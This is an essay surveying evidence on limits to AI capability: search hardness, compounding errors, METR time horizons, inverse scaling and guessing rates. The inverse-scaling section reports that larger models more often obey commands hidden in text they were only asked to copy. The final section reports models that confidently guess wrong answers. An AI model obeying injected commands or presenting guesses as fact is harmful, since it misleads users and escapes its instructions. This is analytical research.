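Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy still dropped sharply once the puzzles passed a certain size, often by more than half, and longer reasoning did not reliably help.

If models failed because they couldn't search enough, they should do worst on the problems that need the most search. Verma (2026), in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, tested this with two families of logical formulas that have nearly the same ratio of clauses to variables. One made a conventional solver backtrack up to 51 times as often as the other. Llama 3.3 and Mistral 3 were 20 and 17 points more accurate on the family that was easier for the solver, but Llama 4 was 32 points less accurate on it. The average difference across the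 three models was close to zero.

On another type of formula, renaming the variables and shuffling the order cut Llama 3.3's accuracy by 93 points, though neither change affects the logic. The models tested were older open ones that gave only a verdict, so the result may not hold for the best current models. Still, it suggests that a model's failures may be a poor measure of how hard a problem is.

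*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) provides the best evidence on recent models. It tested whether Sol 5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 could identify the terms of a hidden logical rule made up of a long sequence of them. The model saw the terms found so far and 32 rows of new data, and had to identify the next term. There were only 220 possibilities, but to test them the model first had to work out the effect of all the earlier terms on each row.

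| Earlier terms | Sol 5.6 without tools | Sol 5.6 with code | Opus 4.8 without tools | Opus 4.8 with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 50 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Four of Sol's six failures in the bottom row were server errors. To find out why code helped, Koplow and colleagues let two smaller models solve one step with a program, then stopped them from running code on the next step. The models could still see the program and revise their answers, but they scored below 1% because they needed the computer's exact calculation.

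An agent that can run code therefore has little trouble with puzzles of this size. Tests that forbid code measure a model's unaided reasoning, but they are a poor guide to what it could do in practice, where a computer is almost always available.

### Three ways around exponential cost

Learning which options are worth examining can reduce the compute a search needs. If a trained network can narrow 35 legal chess moves to 3 plausible ones, ten times the compute lets the search look about 2.1 moves further ahead instead of 0.65. The network takes more compute to run than a simple rule and may discard the right move, but the savings usually far outweigh these drawbacks.

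Each cell of a Hex board is empty or holds either player's piece, so a 9×9 board has up to 10³⁴ times as many arrangements as a 3×3 board. Jones found that the training compute needed for perfect play rose only sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and one column, or about 118,000-fold from 3×3 to 9×9. Compute still grew exponentially with board width, but far more slowly than the number of arrangements.

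Protein folding is a similar case outside games. Thompson and colleagues cite an early estimate that a moderate-sized protein has perhaps 10³⁰⁰ possible shapes. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts many protein structures accurately without searching through them, because it learned regularities from known structures.

A language model can also hand the search to a conventional solver, a program that people have already optimised for this kind of problem. Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* reports that solvers have found the shortest possible tour of 85,900 cities and a tour of 1.9 million cities within 0.05% of the shortest. It also reports that they have handled planning problems with more than 100 million clauses. Solvers can exploit structure in these problems that random ones lack.

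Solvers also run into exponential growth in compute, but at much larger sizes. In Verma's tests, the solver backtracked about 3 times as often on the harder family of problems as on the easier one at the smallest size, and 51 times as often at about 60 variables, with the gap still widening.

Finding a better algorithm brings the largest gains, and the clearest recent case comes from cryptography. HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that would resist quantum computers, had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a much faster attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. One researcher, who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, gave the model occasional guidance.

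HAWK's security depends on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier work had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the lattice would allow an attack, if anyone could find one efficiently. Mythos found one, which effectively halved the key length. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the expected work needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸.

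That reduces the work by a factor of 2²⁶, or about 67 million. If an attacker's compute grew fourfold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates for training compute, the attacker would need 13 years of growth to match that reduction with the old method. The advantage also grows with the size of the problem. Halving an exponent of 128 reduces the work by a factor of 2⁶⁴, about 18 billion billion, which no budget could match.

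The new attack is still exponential, so larger keys remain infeasible to break. Doubling the key length would restore the original security, but short keys were much of HAWK's appeal. The Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme a day after Anthropic published the attack.

Discoveries on this scale are hard to forecast, and the gains from Anthropic's other attacks varied widely. Mythos made the best attack on a weakened version of the AES cipher 200 to 800 times faster. It also found practical attacks on weakened versions of two other ciphers, LEA and Serpent, where the best earlier attacks needed 2⁸⁶ operations or more. Against the Salsa20 cipher and two hash functions, it gained less than a factor of 10. HAWK was also a relatively new design with a symmetry nobody had exploited. The HAWK attack shows how much computation a better algorithm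 can save, but it doesn't show that one exists for every problem.

Mathematics gives further evidence that AI can search enormous spaces effectively. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a question, open since 1939, about when one set of polynomial equations can be reversed by another. A page of 1,000 symbols drawn from an alphabet of 50 has about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ possible versions, so no amount of compute could find a correct argument by trying them all. The model must have been good at selecting which ideas to pursue. We can't infer from one success how often such attempts fail, but it does show that the size of a search space alone doesn't put a problem beyond AI.

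### Does hardness cap the power of AI?

Some writers draw a much broader conclusion from exponential compute requirements, arguing that if important problems are computationally hard, even a very intelligent machine could achieve little more than people can. Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, argues that computational complexity is a firmer basis than "intelligence" for judging what AI can do.

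Branwen reconstructs the argument from earlier versions by the writers Ramez Naam and Nathan Myhrvold as follows. Most tasks an intelligent agent faces belong to hard classes such as the NP-hard problems, for which nobody knows a method that solves every case in a reasonable time. Agents can therefore solve only small cases, and the best agent will solve cases only slightly larger than its rivals can. Solving slightly larger cases brings slightly greater rewards, which have only small effects in the long run. Superhuman AI would therefore change little.

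The argument's arithmetic is correct. If the compute needed to solve a problem doubles with every added variable, a million times the compute lets an AI handle only about 20 more variables. Branwen accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but rejects most of them.

His first objection is that hardness results usually concern the worst case. As *10 quick takes about AGI* also notes, NP-hardness applies to methods that must handle every possible instance. A delivery company only needs good routes for its own parcels. It can also accept an approximate answer, since the last fraction of a percent of improvement often takes most of the compute. Or it can change the problem, as warehouses do when they paint lines on the floor so that robots don't need good vision.

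Branwen also points out that people face the same hard problems. He quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who writes that to defeat humanity, robots would "merely need to be smarter than us", with better imperfect shortcuts than evolution gave people. Complexity theory by design leaves out how fast a particular machine runs, but that speed can decide a contest between two agents who face the same exponentially hard problems.

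Small advantages can also have large consequences. Branwen compares a chess program rated 3,358 with Magnus Carlsen, whose peak rating was about 2,882. These ratings give the program an expected score of 94% in a single game and a 99.8% chance of winning a five-game match. Chess has the poor returns to search that the argument relies on, yet the best programs are now far better than any human player. This is strong evidence against the claim that a slightly better searcher gets only slightly better results, at least in direct competition.

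Naam also argues that if designing intelligence gets harder with the square of the intelligence required, an AI twice as intelligent as its makers could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. Branwen replies that the AI could copy itself to get a successor 100% as intelligent. Diminishing returns could still slow each further improvement, but they would not reverse progress. Progress would not have to continue forever to be dangerous if it stopped well above the human level.

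A commenter who studies complexity theory, lazygraduatestudent, replied to Branwen that many problems are hard in practice as well as in theory, and that AI may never predict chaotic systems very well, but didn't think these limits would stop an AI from killing everyone.

Computational hardness puts some tasks out of reach, such as breaking a well-designed cipher with a long enough key, but an attacker rarely has to break the cipher. Branwen notes that the documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed the US National Security Agency getting around encryption by stealing keys, exploiting software bugs and tampering with computers in the post. The difficulty of breaking a cipher is a poor guide to the difficulty of these other methods.

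## Long chains of steps

Stealing a key or exploiting a software bug doesn't require an exponential search, but it usually takes many steps. An intruder has to find a weak machine, get in, work out what it connects to, find a password and move on, and a mistake at any point can end the attempt. Even if every step is easy, the chance that all of them succeed falls exponentially with the number of steps.

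### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent completes each step with probability p, the steps are independent, and any failure ruins the task. The agent then completes n steps with probability pⁿ. Setting this equal to one half gives the length of chain that it completes half the time:

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p).

When errors are rare, the number of steps an agent can complete with a 50% chance of success is about 0.69 divided by its error rate per step. An agent that makes a tenth as many errors can therefore complete chains about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

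| Success per step | Steps completed with 50% probability | With 80% probability | With 99% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests of short tasks hide this kind of progress. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% looks like a plateau on a test of single steps, but it extends the chain from 69 steps to 693.

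The experiment removed the need for knowledge or planning. Models got a dictionary that matched words to numbers, and on every turn they had to look up a list of words and add the numbers to a running total. Larger models kept the total right for many more turns than smaller ones, even when both were almost perfect on a single turn. When allowed to reason before answering, GPT-5 carried out more than 1,000 steps in one turn and Claude Sonnet 4 about 400.

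Compounding alone doesn't make the returns to compute strong. If halving the error rate takes about 90 times the training compute, as Fogelson and colleagues' figures imply, then doubling the chain's length also takes about 90 times the compute. At that rate, chains would lengthen very slowly unless something else also improved.

### A half-life for tasks

Ord (2025), in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, applies the same idea to time. He supposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing for every minute that the task would take a person. Its success rate then falls like the radioactivity of a decaying element:

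S(t) = 2^(−t/h),

where t is the human time for the task and h is the half-life, which equals the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is h × log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32h. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of h and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have an 80% horizon of a little over three hours and a 99% horizon of under nine minutes.

Ord found that this one-parameter curve fitted METR's early data on AI agents reasonably well. People's success rates fell more slowly as tasks got longer than the curve predicts, perhaps because people are better at noticing their own mistakes.

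METR's logistic curve allows each AI model its own steepness. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which compares the logistic curve with the half-life model on mathematical programming problems, notes that this requires an extra parameter for every AI model. The choice of curve matters mainly for tasks much longer than the horizon. If both curves give the same 50% and 80% horizons, then on tasks ten times as long as the 50% horizon, the half-life model predicts success about once in 1,000 attempts, while the logistic curve predicts about once in 18. That difference would matter to an attacker who can try many times.

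The half-life model also implies that an agent has a 50% chance of success on every task at its time horizon, which was not true of GPT-5. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce a smooth average curve even if no single task follows it. In that case, retrying a failed task helps less than the half-life model predicts.

### Where the simple model breaks

An agent that can recover from mistakes can complete much longer tasks. If it fails on 1% of steps but notices and repairs 90% of those failures, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage. The task length at which it succeeds half the time then rises from 69 steps to 693, the same gain it would get from making a tenth as many mistakes.

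The gain is larger still when a verifier can check the work along the way. If an agent has to start again after every failed run, it would need about 1,000 runs, or roughly 700,000 steps, to complete a chain of 690 steps that each succeed 99% of the time. With a check after every 69 steps, it only has to repeat the part that failed. Each part takes two attempts on average, so the whole chain takes about 1,400 steps.

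In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) split the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi into its 1,048,575 single moves and gave each move to fresh copies of a small model, which voted until one answer led by a set margin. The system finished without a mistake, although single models in the tests by Shojaee and colleagues began to fail at around 8 disks. But the prompt contained the strategy, and unlike most real projects, the puzzle splits naturally into tiny steps whose correct answers don't depend on judgement.

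Errors can also make further errors more likely. When Sinha and colleagues put wrong answers into a model's record of its earlier turns, its accuracy on later turns fell. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that used extra compute to reason before each answer largely avoided it.

Finally, some steps are much harder than others. If an agent has a 99.9% chance of success at each of 99 steps and a 50% chance at one more, it completes the whole task 45% of the time. Making the 99 easy steps perfectly reliable would raise that only to 50%, so compute used on routine work helps little unless the hard step improves too.

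### Step count and context length

Long tasks also fill an agent's context window, and models often overlook material in the middle of a long text. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tried to separate the effect of more text from the effect of more steps. The study covers nine models and 10,664 attempts at four kinds of artificial task. In three of them, the model keeps account balances, follows a variable through a series of assignments, or applies edits to a short string. In the fourth, it makes tool calls to follow a chain of links, each visible only after the model has inspected the one before.

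Success on the hidden chain collapsed within 16 links, even for models that were perfect at 2.

| Model | 2 links | 4 links | 8 links | 16 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen's success rate fell more steeply than a constant failure rate per link would predict. It completed 8 links 87% of the time, so at a constant rate it would have completed 16 about 76% of the time, but it did so only 13% of the time. The percentages are consistent with only about 15 attempts each, so single figures are unreliable, but the other tasks show the same pattern. Over long attempts, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third, and models rarely recovered after an error.

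To test the role of context, Mittal gave models the same operations in three ways. In the ordinary version, where the instructions arrived one at a time and the model kept the full history, each doubling of the number of steps multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64. When the model kept only a shortened history, the factor was 0.50, so success fell faster. When all the instructions arrived at once, the factor was 0.67, hardly different from the ordinary version, but the models did worse than in that version at every length.

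This is good evidence that cutting an agent's history can do harm, but weaker evidence that context length doesn't matter, because the shortened version also removed work the model might have needed. All nine models were also well behind the best of 2026. The study's projections to other benchmarks are doubtful too. From an average reliability of 61% per step, it projects 42% success over 8 steps, but 0.61⁸ is about 2%.

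### Planning and execution

An agent can fail by choosing the wrong steps or by carrying out the right ones badly. Sinha and colleagues gave their models the plan, so they tested only execution. Researchers have tested planning mostly against classical planners, programs that search for a sequence of actions leading from a given starting state to a goal.

The best-known early test was *PlanBench*, by Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues (2023). In its main task, Blocksworld, a model must rearrange stacks of blocks one block at a time. GPT-4 solved about a third of the problems, and almost none when the researchers replaced the names of actions and objects with misleading words. This renaming makes no difference to a classical planner, which uses only the logical structure of the problem.

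OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, soon did much better than earlier models. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) found that it solved 97.8% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones, but only about 24% of larger problems that needed 20 to 40 steps. The classical planner Fast Downward solved all the standard problems in a fraction of a second each.

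Those results are now out of date. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, used harder problems from an international planning competition. GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, a strong classical planner. Disguising the names still lowered the scores of all the language models, but by less than in earlier studies. In one year, a general-purpose model had caught up with a program built specifically for such problems.

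The comparison leaves out cost, and the classical planner is much cheaper to run. A language model can also use a classical planner. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2025), the same three researchers had models write short programs that estimate how far each state is from the goal. A simple planner using these estimates did better than established planners with hand-designed ones. The model only has to write the program, and ordinary code then does the long search without slips.

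All these problems come with a complete description of the possible actions and their effects. An agent in an unfamiliar computer network has to discover both, so its plan will often be wrong because it lacks information. Tests with longer and more realistic tasks combine planning, execution and recovery from mistakes, which makes them better evidence about autonomy but harder to interpret.

### METR's longer tasks

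METR's time horizon is the most widely used measure of this combined ability. By early 2026, its first task suite had few tasks left that were hard for the best models. METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but the larger suite soon became too easy for the best models as well.

The time-horizon estimates became very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about five hours. In January, Cotra had forecast that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours.

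In November 2026, METR published results from a new suite of much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The results from the two suites agree fairly well, since starting from 12 hours in February and doubling at that rate gives about 46 hours by September.

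Horizons that double every 3.6 months grow tenfold in a year. Epoch AI estimated in early 2025 that effective compute was growing about 12-fold a year. If horizons lengthened only because lower loss meant fewer errors per step, 12 times the compute would lengthen them by about half. Most of the growth must have come from other improvements, most likely reinforcement learning on long tasks, better use of tools and better recovery from mistakes. The trend is therefore hard to derive from scaling laws, and the slow fall in loss as compute grows is a poor reason to expect the trend to stop.

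The new suite also has a few tasks that depend on judgement, and models do worse on them. The headline horizon describes work with a checkable answer.

### How far to trust the trend

The horizons are much less certain than the rate at which they grow. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data because the original method treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although it comes from a few successful attempts, or from an expert's guess if nobody succeeded. Allowing for this uncertainty widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Counting failed human attempts as well raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because the tasks were harder for people than the times from successful attempts suggest.

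A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor, so the growth rate stays the same.

Errors that grow with task length are more serious. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. Long tasks could also look longer than they are. If recorded time rose as the 1.2th power of true time, a measured doubling time of 3.6 months would really be 4.3 months. The new suite is more exposed to such errors because, as Faisal reports, most of its human times are estimates.

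Nguyen and Fithian found that 29% of the 228 older tasks used values from experts rather than measured times. Their main objection is that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, which mostly concerns models from before 2025. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises almost in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, so each doubling of human time adds roughly the same amount of difficulty. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

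They also found that giving all models the same steepness predicted unseen results better than METR's original method on 11 of 12 measures. With a shared steepness, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, as in Ord's model. Much of the apparent variation in that fraction between models may therefore be noise.

The small number of tasks also makes the trend less reliable. *How to game the METR plot* points out that progress in 2025 fell between horizons of one and four hours, a range with only 14 tasks. A lab that happened to train on similar work could have noticeably shifted the trend. METR (2026) found that the choice of statistical method matters more as models approach the top of the task suite, and correcting one mistake cut recent horizon estimates by up to 20%.

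At the current rate of growth, these errors correspond to fairly short periods. A 20% correction equals about five weeks of progress, a factor of 2.3 equals a little over four months, and the 12-fold width of Cotra's interval equals about 13 months. For a forecast several years ahead, uncertainty about the growth rate matters more than these errors, and uncertainty about which tasks the trend applies to matters most.

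### What longer tasks cost

AISI also found that in cybersecurity and software, an agent's compute needs rise with the time a task takes a human. Tokens grow roughly as that time to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a 40-hour task takes 13 to 40 times as many tokens as a one-hour task. That growth is modest compared with exponential search, and at the lower end of the range, the number of tokens per hour of human work falls as tasks get longer.

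The law describes attempts that succeed, and it leaves out failures. Under the half-life model, the expected number of tokens per success is proportional to

tᵃ × 2^(t/h),

where a is the power between 0.7 and 1.0. For tasks much shorter than the horizon, the first factor dominates and cost rises about in line with length. Beyond the horizon, the second takes over. A task five times as long as the horizon needs 32 attempts on average, and one ten times as long needs 1,024.

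More tokens on their own extend a horizon less than the power law suggests. If running out of tokens were the only obstacle, a token budget 20 times as large would make tasks 20 to 70 times as long feasible. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, that increase extended the 80% horizon sevenfold. Using more tokens can also be expensive. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that top researchers at OpenAI run up as much as $23,000 a day in computing costs for coding agents.

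MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, gives an idea of what agents can do when they can check their work often. The agent can run a command-line program but can't see its source code, and it has to write a new program that behaves the same way. In 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code. The researchers guessed that this would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI. The model fell short on larger programs, though its results kept improving with more tokens.

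Even two weeks is about 80 working hours, far beyond the 12-hour horizon that METR measured for the same model. Much of the difference comes from having the original program, which fully specifies what the new one should do. The agent can compare the two, find an error soon after making it, and fix it before building on it. It can also split a toolkit of separate commands into parts. MirrorCode shows that length alone is no longer a serious obstacle for work of this kind, but most projects don't come with a finished copy to compare against.

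### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

The strongest challenge to the trend comes from data on how agents perform on tasks at OpenAI and Google. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these data with benchmark-based horizons. For the same models at 80% reliability, the benchmark-based horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the best model available on September 1, the benchmark-based horizon is 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's.

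Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Faisal also gives 9 minutes for Google, but an adjusted figure of 16 minutes for OpenAI. Naam concludes that forecasts built on METR's trend badly overstate what AI can do in real research.

The companies' reports support this point. OpenAI acknowledged in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that its models do worse on tasks from its own staff than on METR's original suite. Udinmwen reports that its agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) likewise finds that AI is automating some parts of research while people remain involved.

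The OpenAI figures also show that the size of the gap depends heavily on the 80% threshold. If the success rate at three hours is 46%, the half-life model gives a 50% horizon of about 2.7 hours and an 80% horizon of about 50 minutes, which is several times Naam's figure. The success rate on the company's tasks must therefore drop early and then decline slowly, as it would if some tasks failed regardless of their length.

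Critics of Naam have suggested one such cause, which is that some of the tasks were impossible. Staff may ask for an experiment that can't work or leave out information the agent needs, whereas METR designs its tasks to be self-contained. If a share u of tasks is impossible and the rest follow a half-life, then

S(t) = (1 − u) × 2^(−t/h).

If 15% of tasks are impossible, the 50% horizon falls by only about a quarter, but the 80% horizon falls from 0.32 to 0.09 half-lives. If 20% are impossible, even a perfect agent has no 80% horizon. Both OpenAI figures fit this formula if about one task in six is impossible and the rest have a half-life of about three and a half hours.

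That fit doesn't prove the critics right, since two adjustable numbers can always match two data points. The results would look the same if there were a kind of work at which the agent almost always fails, and the 75% failure rate on complex coding suggests that there is. An employer would also care little whether a failure was the agent's fault. Still, the agent completes nearly half of the tasks lasting two to four hours, so its 80% horizon of 12 minutes should not be read as the length of the longest useful task it can do.

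Another reply concerns the benchmark side of the comparison, where Naam converts scores on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, into METR horizons. Nguyen and Fithian note that this index, unlike the time horizon, isn't tied to an outside quantity such as human time, so the conversion adds its own error. If METR's 50% horizon for the best models is a working week, the half-life model gives an 80% horizon of about 13 hours, about half of Naam's 26.7. That alone would cut the ratio for OpenAI from 133 to about 65.

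Some critics also suggest that comparing the best model anywhere with another company's internal data is unfair, because Anthropic is far ahead. Naam's same-model comparison largely avoids this problem, and the difference is still a factor of 33.

At 50% reliability, the gap is smaller, with a 40-hour week about 15 times the 2.7 hours estimated from OpenAI's data. Differences in how human time is counted could explain much of that. METR times people who are new to a project, and in its early experiments, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers to fix the same problems. A job that takes an OpenAI researcher three hours might take METR's newcomers two days. METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests are used. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable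 work.

So Naam is right that nobody should read METR's horizon as the length of job an AI can take over from an experienced employee. But his figures don't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, and a constant gap would only delay the same growth. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a gap of a factor of 15 means a delay of 14 months, and a factor of 133 means a delay of about 25 months.

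Naam's more important argument is that the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. If that continued, forecasts based on METR's trend would be wrong by years. But four months is a short period, and the tasks were changing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes staff handing agents increasingly complex work, including some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. As people learn to trust an agent with harder three-hour tasks, its measured success at three hours can stall while its ability rises. Testing each new model on a fixed set of real internal tasks would show whether ability was growing more slowly or the tasks were getting harder.

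## Tasks where more compute makes the answer worse

On some tasks, extra compute lowers a model's score, an effect called inverse scaling. Exponential search and long chains of steps can make extra compute nearly useless, but they don't make the model's answers worse. Inverse scaling can appear when developers train larger models or when a model reasons for longer, and the two cases mostly involve different tasks.

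### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Much of the evidence on larger models comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest that McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues describe in *Inverse Scaling* (2023). Entrants competed for up to $250,000 by submitting sets of at least 300 questions on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. The organisers ran the questions on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind whose training compute varied by a factor of about 100,000. Some of these models were private, so entrants could not pick questions that happened to confuse only the public ones.

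Anyone can create inverse scaling by marking right answers as wrong, since better models will then score lower. To rule this out, the organisers paid people to answer a sample of questions from each winning task. Their answers matched the official ones at least 98% of the time.

The contest drew 99 submissions, and eleven won the smallest prize of $5,000. Nobody won a larger one, because no entry showed convincingly that the failure it demonstrated would have serious consequences outside a test. McKenzie and colleagues suggested four causes for the eleven results.

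| Task | What the model has to do | Suspected cause |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence without fixing its mistakes | Memorised text outweighs instructions |
| Memo Trap | Give a famous quotation a different ending | Memorised text outweighs instructions |
| Redefine | Use a new meaning for a familiar symbol | Memorised text outweighs instructions |
| Prompt Injection | Copy a sentence without obeying a command in it | Memorised text outweighs instructions |
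| Modus Tollens | Judge whether a deduction is valid | Imitation of human mistakes |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern | An easier task resembles the real one |
| NeQA | Answer a question that contains "not" | An easier task resembles the real one |
| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures, not decimal places | An easier task resembles the real one |
| Into the Unknown | Choose the fact that adds new information | An easier task resembles the real one |
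| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, not its outcome | Correct but misleading examples |
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation after many with the same answer | Correct but misleading examples |

In the Memo Trap task, memorised text can outweigh instructions. One question asks for a quotation that ends in the word "heavy" and supplies the opening, "Absence makes the heart grow". Larger models, which have memorised more of their training text, were more likely to give the familiar ending, "fonder".

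In one question from the Modus Tollens task, the model is told that if John has a pet, then he has a dog, and that he doesn't have a dog. It is then asked whether it follows that he has no pet. Small models were almost always right on this task and larger ones almost always wrong. People often get this kind of deduction wrong, so the training text may contain many examples of the mistake. However, the correct answer to every question was "yes", so the whole drop in accuracy could have happened because larger models were less likely to say yes.

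NeQA adds "not" to ordinary quiz questions. In one example, the question is what a beagle is not a type of, and the options are "dog" and "pigeon". Small models chose more or less at random. Larger models had learned that a beagle is a dog but answered as if the "not" were missing, so they chose "dog" and did worse than chance.

Hindsight Neglect gives the model ten example bets, each correctly labeled as a good or bad decision. In these examples, every good bet won and every bad one lost. The model then has to judge a bet that won despite having a 94% chance of losing $50 and only a 6% chance of winning $5. The bet loses about $47 on average, so taking it was a mistake. Larger models had learned from the examples that winning bets are good decisions, so they approved of this one.

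On the Prompt Injection task, models got better at copying sentences until training compute reached about 10²¹ operations, then got worse because they had become capable enough to follow the commands inside the sentences. McKenzie and colleagues expected this weakness to last longer than most, since training didn't teach models to distinguish instructions from other text.

### Curves that turn back up

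*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) repeated the eleven tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which used about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. On six tasks, accuracy fell as models grew and then rose again. On Repetitive Algebra, accuracy rose throughout. Accuracy was still falling at the largest size only on Redefine, Prompt Injection, Pattern Match Suppression and Into the Unknown.

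Wei and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models can do only the easier task that resembles the real one, while the largest can do the real one. They didn't test this explanation. It fits NeQA well, but explains less clearly why a larger model should stop preferring memorised text.

Despite the upturn, the largest PaLM model still did no better than the smallest on several of the tasks. Adding a single worked example to the prompt ended the steady decline on all four remaining tasks. When the example also showed step-by-step reasoning, accuracy on Modus Tollens was close to 100% at every model size.

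OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 100% on Hindsight Neglect and almost as well on Modus Tollens and Repetitive Algebra, but it did worse than every GPT-3 model on Memo Trap.

Reasoning models from 2025 have removed most of the remaining inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 on nine of the tasks, leaving out Prompt Injection and Sig Figs. All three models scored above 98% on Modus Tollens, and most got nearly everything right on the two tasks with misleading examples. The exception was again Memo Trap, where Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with reasoning than without.

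Anyone who extrapolated the falling performance curves in 2022 would have been wrong about most of these tasks within a fivefold increase in compute. Inverse scaling in small models is therefore weak evidence that large models will do poorly on a task.

### Confident guessing

A more capable model can still guess when it doesn't know the answer. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions that models may decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly. In fall 2026 this rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Yet GPT-6.2 Astra was behind only Claude Fable 5.2 in the share of questions answered correctly, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

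The guessing rate doesn't measure how much a model knows. A model that knows 40% of the answers and guesses on half of the rest is wrong on 30% of all questions. One that knows 70% and guesses on 60% of the rest is wrong on 18%, despite its higher guessing rate. More knowledge therefore reduces errors even if the model is no better at recognising what it doesn't know.

Training choices explain the differences in guessing better than scale does. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, with only about a billion parameters, had the lowest guessing rate on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, at 1%. Among large models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 scored within a point of each other on the firm's general index that fall, but Carbon guessed on 11% of the questions it couldn't answer and Opus on 50%.

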